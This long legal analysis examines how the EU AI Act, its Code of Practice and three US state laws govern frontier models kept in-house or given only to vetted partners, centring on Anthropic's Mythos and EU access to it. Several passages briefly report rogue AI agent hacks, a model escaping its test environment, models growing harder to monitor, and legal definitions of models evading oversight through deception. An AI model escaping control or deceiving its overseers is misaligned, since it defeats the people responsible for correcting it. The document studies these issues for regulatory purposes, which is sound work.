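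The Code lets the developer decide whom to trust, and sets no maximum number of users and no standard for checking them. But safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, and Samwald and colleagues require more thorough testing of the safeguards a developer relies on most. If a developer argues that a hacking model is safe because its users are vetted, it should test whether an impostor could pass the checks or a criminal could use a partner's stolen password. Tests of how often the model refuses harmful requests would provide little evidence about either.

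### Outside evaluators and confidentiality

A signatory must also bring in independent evaluators before releasing a systemic-risk model, unless the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or it searches early and still cannot find qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty. Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to have adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards.

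This is stricter than the Act, under which internal testing can satisfy Article 55, according to Steptoe's summary. It is also stricter than the voluntary arrangement between Anthropic and METR, because a signatory cannot simply decide against outside testing. The developer still chooses the evaluators but must explain its choice to the AI Office.

After release, the Code requires free access for an adequate number of independent evaluators, so some outsiders may use a restricted model without being customers. The Code lets the developer set selection criteria and security measures. The developer normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, but it may do so if publication would materially increase the risk, for example by teaching readers how to bypass the model's safeguards.

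A developer can keep much of the Model Report secret from the public, but the AI Office receives it without redactions, except where national security laws require them. A US developer might use that exception to withhold the results of classified tests with a government agency, and the AI Office could then miss some of the most important evidence about a hacking model.

The public receives at most a summary. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires one only as far as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It could argue that a summary is unnecessary when the public cannot use the model. But people outside the programme can still be victims of an attack, and those who defend hospitals or power grids would benefit from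 knowing what such models can do.

### Duties that cover development

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but several duties concern that period. The notice may be due before training starts. Article 55(1)(b), as Eduverse reproduces it, covers risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its supply and use. The Commission also considers pre-training the start of a model's lifecycle.

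Most of the conflict disappears if the duties begin when a model is placed on the market but also cover its earlier history. The European Commission takes roughly this view, describing the Act as regulating models "that are placed on the Union market, including their development and use". On this reading, a developer that releases a model in June must be able to document its training in January and show that it assessed the risks of that work. It has to prepare before release, because it cannot later recreate every intermediate version or work out who had access to each one.

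This explanation does not work for the notice, which would serve little purpose if it were due only on release. In Article 52, "provider" is best read to include a developer that intends to place the model on the EU market. The specific rule on notice then prevails over the general exclusion for development. The notice interferes very little with research, since the developer does not need permission to train.

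Recital 112 refers to the planning of training in general. This weighs against a narrower reading, which a developer could argue for, that "will be met" applies only to a model already on the market below the threshold that further training will take above it. Most new models pass the threshold before anyone can buy them, so the narrower reading would deprive the Commission of early notice in the cases where it is most useful.

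A developer that does dangerous training work without assessing the risks probably does not break the Act if it has not yet placed the model on the market, because Article 2(8) excludes work done before then. If it later releases the model, the lack of an earlier assessment could count against it. A signatory has promised more, since Measure 4.2 covers development, but a voluntary promise cannot bring excluded work within the Act.

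Once a model is on the market, the exclusion no longer covers the provider's further work on it. If Anthropic further trains the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it must therefore assess the risks during that training. A new pre-training run would again be excluded.

### If the model never reaches the market

Suppose the developer that planned 2.3 × 10^25 operations notifies the Commission because it intends to supply European banks. Tests then reveal a fault, and the developer shelves the model without letting staff use it for ordinary work. The duties in Articles 53 to 55 therefore never begin. The Commission knows about the planned model and its expected computation, but it receives no Model Report. Article 52 does not specify what happens to a notice when the planned release is cancelled.

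The most serious consequence is that the AI Act would not require the developer to secure a shelved model, even though a thief could do as much harm with it as with one on sale. The developer has commercial reasons to guard the model's weights, and other laws may apply, but neither guarantees protection in proportion to the harm the model could cause.

The result changes if staff in the EU use the model through an internal tool. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the exception for purely internal processes does not cover systemic-risk models. On that view, internal use in the EU triggers all the duties, including publishing a training-data summary, even if nobody outside the company could use the model.

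Even if all the staff are in the United States, the AI Office may still learn something about the model from reports on other models. A signatory with a model on the EU market must outline its plans for the next six months, the AI models it will use in that work and how more advanced models may differ. An unreleased model could appear in any of these descriptions. But the Code does not require a separate report on it, and a company that has not signed the Code might disclose less.

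A developer still has duties for a model that it has sold and then withdrawn. Signatories must protect the weights until they securely delete or publish them, or until an openly available model is more capable. They must also keep the documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. A developer that supplies a model to one European bank for a week may therefore have to protect it for years, but has no such duty under the Act for a more powerful model that it has used only in California.

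## What the Commission can enforce, and how it sought access to Mythos

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information about a general-purpose AI model, test it, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its provider. Most of these powers apply only to companies that the Act already covers as providers, so they are weakest for a model that a US developer keeps in-house. The Commission does not appear to have used any of them to get access to Mythos. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, before the powers applied, and the agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September.

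### The powers and their triggers

| Article | Power | Trigger | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel alerts the AI Office to a systemic risk | The panel's own concern | An alert creates no duty for the developer |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information | A need to assess compliance, or a reasoned request from the panel | Only a provider has to answer |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | Insufficient information under Article 91, or an investigation of systemic risk | The AI Office must first consult the AI Board |
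| 93 | The Commission requests corrective measures, or restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Market measures affect supply, not possession |
| 101 | The Commission fines the provider | An intentional or negligent breach | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists the remaining articles in this part of the Act, which cover enforcement in general (Article 88), monitoring (Article 89) and companies' procedural rights (Article 94). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 89(2) lets a business that builds a model into its own system complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. This right is less useful for a withheld model, because few businesses have access to one and those that do may not want to annoy the company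 that selected them.

The Commission can request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

Sources disagree on whether the Commission can fine a company for ignoring its first request. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it can do so only if the company also ignores a second request. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that refusing one request is enough. The Act's wording favours Stan, because Article 91 doesn't distinguish between first and second requests, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers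 of general-purpose AI models* lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine. In practice the Commission would probably send a second request, because a large fine for ignoring only one would be hard to defend in court.

**Evaluation.** The AI Office can evaluate a model for either of two reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can check compliance if the provider's answers under Article 91 were insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, and does not have to request information first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board's next meeting is due in early March 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, but Article 92 does not require the consultation to happen at a meeting.

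Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, the European Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code, access to the machines that host it and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer cannot monitor the tests. A Glasswing partner that uses Mythos through an API gets far less access.

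Such access would also put a copy of the weights in Brussels, giving thieves another target. The regulation requires outside experts to maintain security protocols but sets no technical standard for the Commission's own test environment. The Commission must also consider any contracts between an expert and the provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, which assessed Anthropic's internal research in October 2026, could face questions about its independence if the Commission wanted it to evaluate Mythos.

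**Corrective measures.** Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission may ask the provider to reduce that risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

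The first of these does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties that matter most for a withheld model, including risk assessment and protection against theft. If a provider guards its weights badly, the Commission has to evaluate the model before it can request better security under Article 93. It could instead fine the provider for breaching Article 55 or restrict the model's sale, but neither would directly secure the weights. A provider may also offer commitments during a structured dialogue (a formal discussion with the AI Office), which the Commission can then make binding.

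**Alerts.** The scientific panel has 60 members, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). An alert from the panel can lead the Commission to evaluate a model or designate it as posing systemic risk. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. Its members may see warning signs in published research or in an incident at another company, but they have little else to go on when nobody outside the developer can use the model.

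The Commission can fine a provider for, among other things, breaching the Act, withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, or of the day a continuing breach ends. Each information request restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

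Anthropic would have a good argument against a fine for any breach before 2 August 2026. A breach that continued after that date, such as a missing summary of training data, would be easier to punish.

### Models that are not on the EU market

Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand information, access and corrective measures from providers, and Article 101 allows fines only against providers. A developer that uses a model only in California probably has no provider's duties for that model, so the Commission would have no one to address its demands to. The panel could still alert the Commission to the model, but the Commission would have no clear power to act.

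Because Anthropic and OpenAI already sell other models in Europe, the Commission can ask them for "any additional information" it needs to assess their compliance, which may include facts about an unreleased model. For example, the AI Office could reasonably ask about an internal model to check the six-month development plans in a signatory's Model Report.

Testing an internal model is harder to justify. Article 92 gives the Commission access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so an evaluation of a public model doesn't automatically extend to the company's other models. It does extend to other versions of the same model. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are legally the same model, Anthropic's sale of Fable 5 in the EU also entitles the Commission to evaluate Mythos 5. This may be the Commission's best way to gain access to a model that a developer supplies only to vetted users.

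A developer with no EU products could reply that it is not a provider and refuse to answer. The facts that would prove it wrong, such as where a partner's engineers work, may be in its own files, so the Commission would need evidence from somewhere else. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints, and either could supply that evidence.

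An order to withdraw a model has no practical effect if the model is not on sale in the EU. Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops a system from reaching the market, and recall takes it back from its users or disables it. Applied to models by analogy, neither would require a developer to delete the weights, stop training or keep its own US staff from using the model. If Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos from the EU, its American partners could still use it. The harshest market measure in the Act would therefore restrict the model roughly as much as a cautious developer already had.

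Measures to reduce risk are more promising because Article 93 does not limit them to supply in the EU. After an evaluation, the Commission could, for example, ask a provider to improve the protection of its weights on a server in Oregon. It could do so only if the Act covered the provider and the evaluation had worrying results.

Stan also writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This is too broad, because the Act excludes development work before a model is placed on the market. The claim may hold when a developer has notified the Commission of a model it plans to sell in the EU, since the duty to notify already applies to the developer as a provider.

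The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, before it opens proceedings for a fine. These measures may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act. Announcing a European launch without notifying the Commission could justify such a finding.

The provider might object that the Commission gave itself this power. Articles 92 and 101 authorise detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings on fines, but blocking a launch arguably falls under neither. The Commission could answer that a fine two years later would be little use if the harm came in the first week. The courts have not decided the question, and even if the Commission won, blocking the launch would only keep the model out of the EU.

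### From the April announcement to ENISA's tests

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview four months before the Commission's enforcement powers applied, and European agencies knew little about the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico contacted officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic over the Code of Practice, but did not answer when asked whether those talks included Mythos.

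The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already tried Mythos Preview. It concluded in April that the model was significantly better at hacking than earlier models, though it could not say for sure whether the model could break into well-defended systems. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped to draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was left out because Anthropic had not put the model on the market.

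In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, its model for security work. KFGO reported that George Osborne, the former British finance minister who heads OpenAI's programme for governments, had written to the Commission and the member states about sharing defensive tools with trusted European bodies. By then the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, said these exchanges were good but it was too early to speculate about access.

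A Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, and Regnier did not answer directly. Anthropic may therefore not have refused anything by then. Regnier also could not say who would use OpenAI's model, though he mentioned ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission department that the AI Office belongs to. When Politico asked how these bodies would keep such a model secure, he promised precautions "where needed" but gave no details.

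During the month, thirty Members of the European Parliament asked for ENISA to be able to test the new models, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*. In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access, but Bloomberg reported that the two sides then spent months arguing over the type and scope of that access.

Mint, citing an early June CNBC report, wrote that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed US government permission to share the model, and that the EU had raised the matter with Washington. The US restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 later that month made the talks even harder. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that on 14 July members of a parliamentary committee questioned an Anthropic employee about US control over access to such models.

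OpenAI's offer led to access sooner, though not at once. Mint described the EU as having secured GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, but Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that access to OpenAI's tool began in July. ENISA works with OpenAI's models through the Daybreak programme. An analysis of one EU project's code found four flaws. The most serious was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking security flaws, and could have let an attacker reuse an old account-recovery link to take over an account. The developers have fixed all four.

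On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that access came three months after the model's release to selected partners. ENISA already had GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). TecnoAndroid reported that ENISA had received that model about a week after launch.

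ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, then the latest version. The UK institute didn't have it either, according to an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, but as of early December, neither the company nor the Commission appears to have announced that ENISA had access to either version.

The AI Act's power of access is in Article 92, which gives evaluations to the AI Office, not ENISA. TecnoAndroid is wrong to present the ENISA tests as one of the first uses of this power, and to attribute the power to Article 55, which sets out providers' duties. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and mentioned no formal decision. ENISA therefore tests the model on terms it had to negotiate, without the rights to weights or unlogged access that the implementing regulation provides.

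### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent letters titled "Simple request for information". The date and title come from Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq dates the letters to 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported them on 26 August.

The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the main concern was how they prevented "humans or AI" from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

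The Commission sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not replied to informal enquiries. The recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name them, so the announcement does not show whether Anthropic or OpenAI received the August letters. Virkkunen said some providers got no security questions because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months.

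Both companies had already briefed Commission officials on their hacking incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The article also reported that an official said in July that a more formal follow-up was possible. In September, a Commission spokesperson said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

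By October the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about those incidents because it found their voluntary accounts insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which cites Euronews. Experts doubted that the Act covered tests of a model before its release, but a Commission official thought it could apply if a model's escape from its test environment affected the EU market. That position would help the Commission with a future incident, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition of market placement that depends on supply.

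In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of an article by Maximilian Henning, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. This question is particularly relevant to internal models, because the developer's own monitoring may be the only check on them.

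These are still requests for information, and no evaluation under Article 92, corrective measure or fine had become public by early December. In an open letter in November, a group of civil society organisations, two Members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They also argued that the EU should be able to verify what providers declare about, for example, computing power and test results.

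Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* summarises a Lawfare article on the AI Office's powers by Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School. Christoph had already argued that three early choices would shape how seriously companies and other governments took the EU's approach: the order in which the Office used its powers, how it treated companies that had signed the Code, and how it used structured dialogue. The Commission started with its mildest formal power and has so far not used it on some companies that cooperated.

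This is a sensible start, since an evaluation is expensive and the Commission has to show why it needs one. The AI Office had also announced that it would keep relying on technical discussions and use its formal powers if those discussions were not enough. But a company can answer every question about a withheld model without letting anyone test it. If the Commission never evaluates such models, it will know them mainly from their developers' descriptions.

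### Why access took so long

From April to July the Commission could not compel Anthropic to do anything under the AI Act's rules for models. Even with full powers, it would have had to show that Mythos Preview was on the EU market, which it seemed to deny in its reported remarks in April. Anthropic could therefore decide whether to offer access, to whom and when.

The Commission's lack of powers made a delay possible, but it does not explain why other bodies got access or why Anthropic and OpenAI behaved differently. The UK institute tested Mythos without a legal power to demand it, and OpenAI approached the Commission in May under the same EU rules that left Anthropic free to wait.

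The US government is part of the reason the Commission lacked access. Anthropic said it needed the government's permission, and the June restrictions then interrupted talks that had just begun. The UK institute also lacked Mythos 5.1, which suggests that the obstacle was not specific to EU law. Still, the claim about permission came from Anthropic, which had its own reasons to limit who could examine the model, and the company has invited organisations in more than fifteen countries to use Mythos. US limits may have slowed the talks without determining every term that Anthropic sought.

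The EU was also poorly prepared to receive such a model. In May, Regnier could not say who would receive it or what the security arrangements were. In September, the Commission was still building secure test environments, according to etailment. Clubic reports that the EU's Joint Research Centre was helping with a test platform.

Staffing is a weaker explanation than it was. The Decoder described serious hiring problems at the AI Office in autumn 2025, when the UK institute had a strong reputation among developers and could pay more. By June 2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, but a team of 40 is large enough to start testing a model.

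OpenAI's case gives a rough idea of how much of the delay over Mythos was preparation. Although OpenAI was willing, ENISA got access only in July, about two months after the company's offer in May. Once those arrangements existed, ENISA received GPT-6 Astra in about a week. After Anthropic's offer, ENISA waited more than three months. If the preparations for Mythos took about as long as those with OpenAI, they could account for more than half of that wait, and the US restrictions and the dispute over scope for the rest. One comparison cannot establish this, especially as the two companies may have offered different kinds of access.

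The powers that began on 2 August may have helped to secure the agreement, since ENISA's access followed within six weeks. Anthropic would have known that the Commission could soon demand more than the company was offering. But Anthropic made its offer in May, and no public statement connects the agreement to the powers.

Most of the delay after late May therefore had causes outside the Act, although the Commission had to wait for an offer because of the Act's limits. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 are a better test of the Commission's powers, because Anthropic released 5.2 after those powers took effect and ENISA had no access to 5.1 in September. The Commission can argue that both are versions of models on sale in the EU, and it could request access to them under Article 92. It may prefer to avoid a court case over that argument while it is still building somewhere safe to run them.

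## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois impose duties on developers that train very large models, whether or not they release them. A large company that uses such a model only in-house must publish a plan for managing the risks and regularly send the state summaries of those risks. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The three state laws cover internal use much more clearly than the AI Act does, but they give officials less power to check what developers tell them.

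### Duties that begin with training

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers". The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A frontier model is a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A developer comes under the law as soon as it begins a training run intended to use that much computation, whereas the EU AI Act generally applies only once a model reaches the EU market.

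The threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would be above the EU's threshold but outside SB 53, regardless of its hacking ability. Developers must count later training as well as the original run. If a public model took 8 × 10^25 operations and the developer uses another 3 × 10^25 to train a version for its own researchers, only the internal version is a frontier model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

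The duties on internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an odd test for internal models, because a company that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would be exempt from these duties even if its in-house model were the most capable in the world. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

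### Internal use under SB 53

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. One, in section 22757.12(a)(10), is assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it protects the weights of unreleased models.

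The developer decides how to assess the risk and how much of it to accept. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for what the framework must achieve.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition covers risks from storing a model as well as from using it, so if GPT-6.1 Astra is above the threshold, OpenAI's framework has to cover the security of its weights even if the company never uses the model again. The AI Act probably imposes no such duty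 for a shelved model.

Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

SB 53 does not define internal use. Because it lists "development" and "use" separately, a developer could treat testing a new model as development and leave it out of the summaries. The framework would still apply to that model, but the state might receive no specific information about it.

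A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it and state whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a thief could copy Mythos without triggering a report. Under the EU's Code of Practice, Anthropic would have five days to report the same theft.

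The break-in at Hugging Face exposed the same weakness. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's incident, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this gap a mistake. The law can cover a cyberattack that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage only if the model used deception to defeat its developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking, so this exclusion might not have applied, but the state would still have had to prove both the deception and the higher risk.

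In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover case 1, in which a developer only trains and tests a model.

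**Whistleblowers.** Staff may be the only people outside management who know what an internal model can do. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The protection covers reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

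Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have this protection. An engineer who sees an internal model behave dangerously while writing code would normally have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Partner previews and the meaning of "deploy"

Some of SB 53's duties begin only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving one outside user access is enough, even without a public release, unless the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

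A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model, giving the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. All of this information can go in a system card.

Assuming Mythos Preview's training exceeded 10^26 operations, Project Glasswing was a deployment because its partners used the model mainly for their own security work, not to test it for Anthropic. The report was due when the first partner received access for that work. Partners had the model weeks before the announcement on 7 April. If Anthropic did not publish the system card until that day, the report was late, unless the early access was mainly for evaluating the model.

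Anthropic could argue that it gave partners access to the model mainly for evaluation. SB 53 does not specify whose purpose counts, and a developer may want to learn about its model while a bank wants to secure its code. The law refers to the purpose of making the model available, which suggests that the developer's purpose counts. But a developer that charges for access, or lets partners use the model in their daily work, would struggle to show that evaluation was its main purpose.

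The exclusion is clearer than the AI Act about cases where a public agency only tests a model. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview were an evaluation, so Anthropic did not deploy the model by supplying it to the institute. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 look similar. ENISA's work with OpenAI's models is different because the agency was using them to find flaws in an EU project's code.

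When a developer sells a version with safeguards and restricts access to the full one, both are deployed. The developer needs a new transparency report for each new model and each "substantially modified version". Its framework must explain how it decides when a modification is substantial, so Anthropic has considerable influence over whether Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 need separate reports. If one report covers both, it should describe the risks of the version with fewer safeguards.

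The public can therefore learn more about a restricted release from California's law than from the AI Act's duties and the Code, which may require the developer to publish only a summary of the training data. A developer can redact its transparency report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that never leaves the company.

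### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as close to California's SB 53, with a few important differences. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment introduced a revenue test for large developers. The act's definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and "deploy" match California's, so New York treats a partner preview as California does.

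The main difference is that New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State" (section 1425 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as covering developers that make their models available in the state. That is too narrow, because the law can also apply to a model that its developer builds or operates there without supplying it to anyone.

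The RAISE Act does not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in California. If researchers in a New York office help train it, the Act applies, and the developer's framework and risk summaries must cover the model's internal use. It is less clear whether the Act applies if New York staff only send questions to a model on a server in Oregon. The model arguably operates partly where its users are, as with the engineer in Dublin under the AI Act.

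A restricted release will often create the necessary link to a state. JPMorganChase, one of the first Glasswing partners, has its headquarters in New York City. If Anthropic gives it a new version of Mythos for the bank's security work after New York's law takes effect, Anthropic will probably be deploying the model in New York and will owe a transparency report. The bank would not become a frontier developer because, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, companies that only use, host or build on others' models fall outside that definition.

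New York's duties are somewhat stricter. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Developers must send their internal-use summaries every three months unless a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services agrees otherwise. That office can share the summaries with other government bodies, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

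A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, even if only its own staff will use the model. The statement gives the company's addresses, main owners and contacts, but it does not have to list models, so it would not reveal an unreleased one. Unlike SB 53, the New York State Senate's text has no section on whistleblowers.

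### Illinois and the independent audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the California and New York laws, and requires the same kind of framework and internal-use summaries. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The duty to have a framework begins a year later. The clause on summaries has no later start date, so it appears to apply from 2027. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, and the law protects whistleblowers much as SB 53 does.

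Its definition of "deploy" also excludes access given mainly for "researching" the model. This exclusion would cover a university that studies how Mythos reaches its answers, but not a bank that uses Mythos to research flaws in its own software, because the research must be about the model.

From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year to check whether the developer complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor can also read unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that this happen on its premises and that the auditor take no copies.

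The term "compliance audit", used in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, describes the Illinois audits more accurately than "safety audits", used in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor can report that a developer skipped a risk assessment its framework required. The law does not require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

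Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois also allows redactions in the copy sent to its emergency management agency and Attorney General, whereas the EU's AI Office normally gets a signatory's Model Report in full. The audit requirement is still an advance for oversight of internal models, because large developers covered by the Illinois law will have to give an auditor access, while METR needed an invitation from Anthropic.

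### The three laws applied to the five cases

The table assumes a large frontier developer whose staff keep using the model after outsiders receive it. For New York, it also assumes the model has the necessary link to the state.

| Case | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Illinois (SB 315, fully from 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training and testing only | Framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Framework, incident reports, disclosure statement | Framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection, annual audit |
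| 2. Use by the developer's staff | Case 1 duties and internal-use summaries | Case 1 duties and internal-use summaries | Case 1 duties and internal-use summaries |
| 3. Selected partners outside the EU | Case 2 duties and a transparency report | Case 2 duties and a transparency report | Case 2 duties and a transparency report |
| 4. Selected partners or agencies in the EU | As case 3, but no transparency report if they mainly develop or evaluate the model | As California, with New York's case 3 duties | As California, with Illinois's case 3 duties; access mainly for research on the model is also left out |
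| 5. Safeguarded version on sale, full version restricted | Case 2 duties and transparency reporting on both versions | Case 2 duties and transparency reporting on both versions | Case 2 duties and transparency reporting on both versions |
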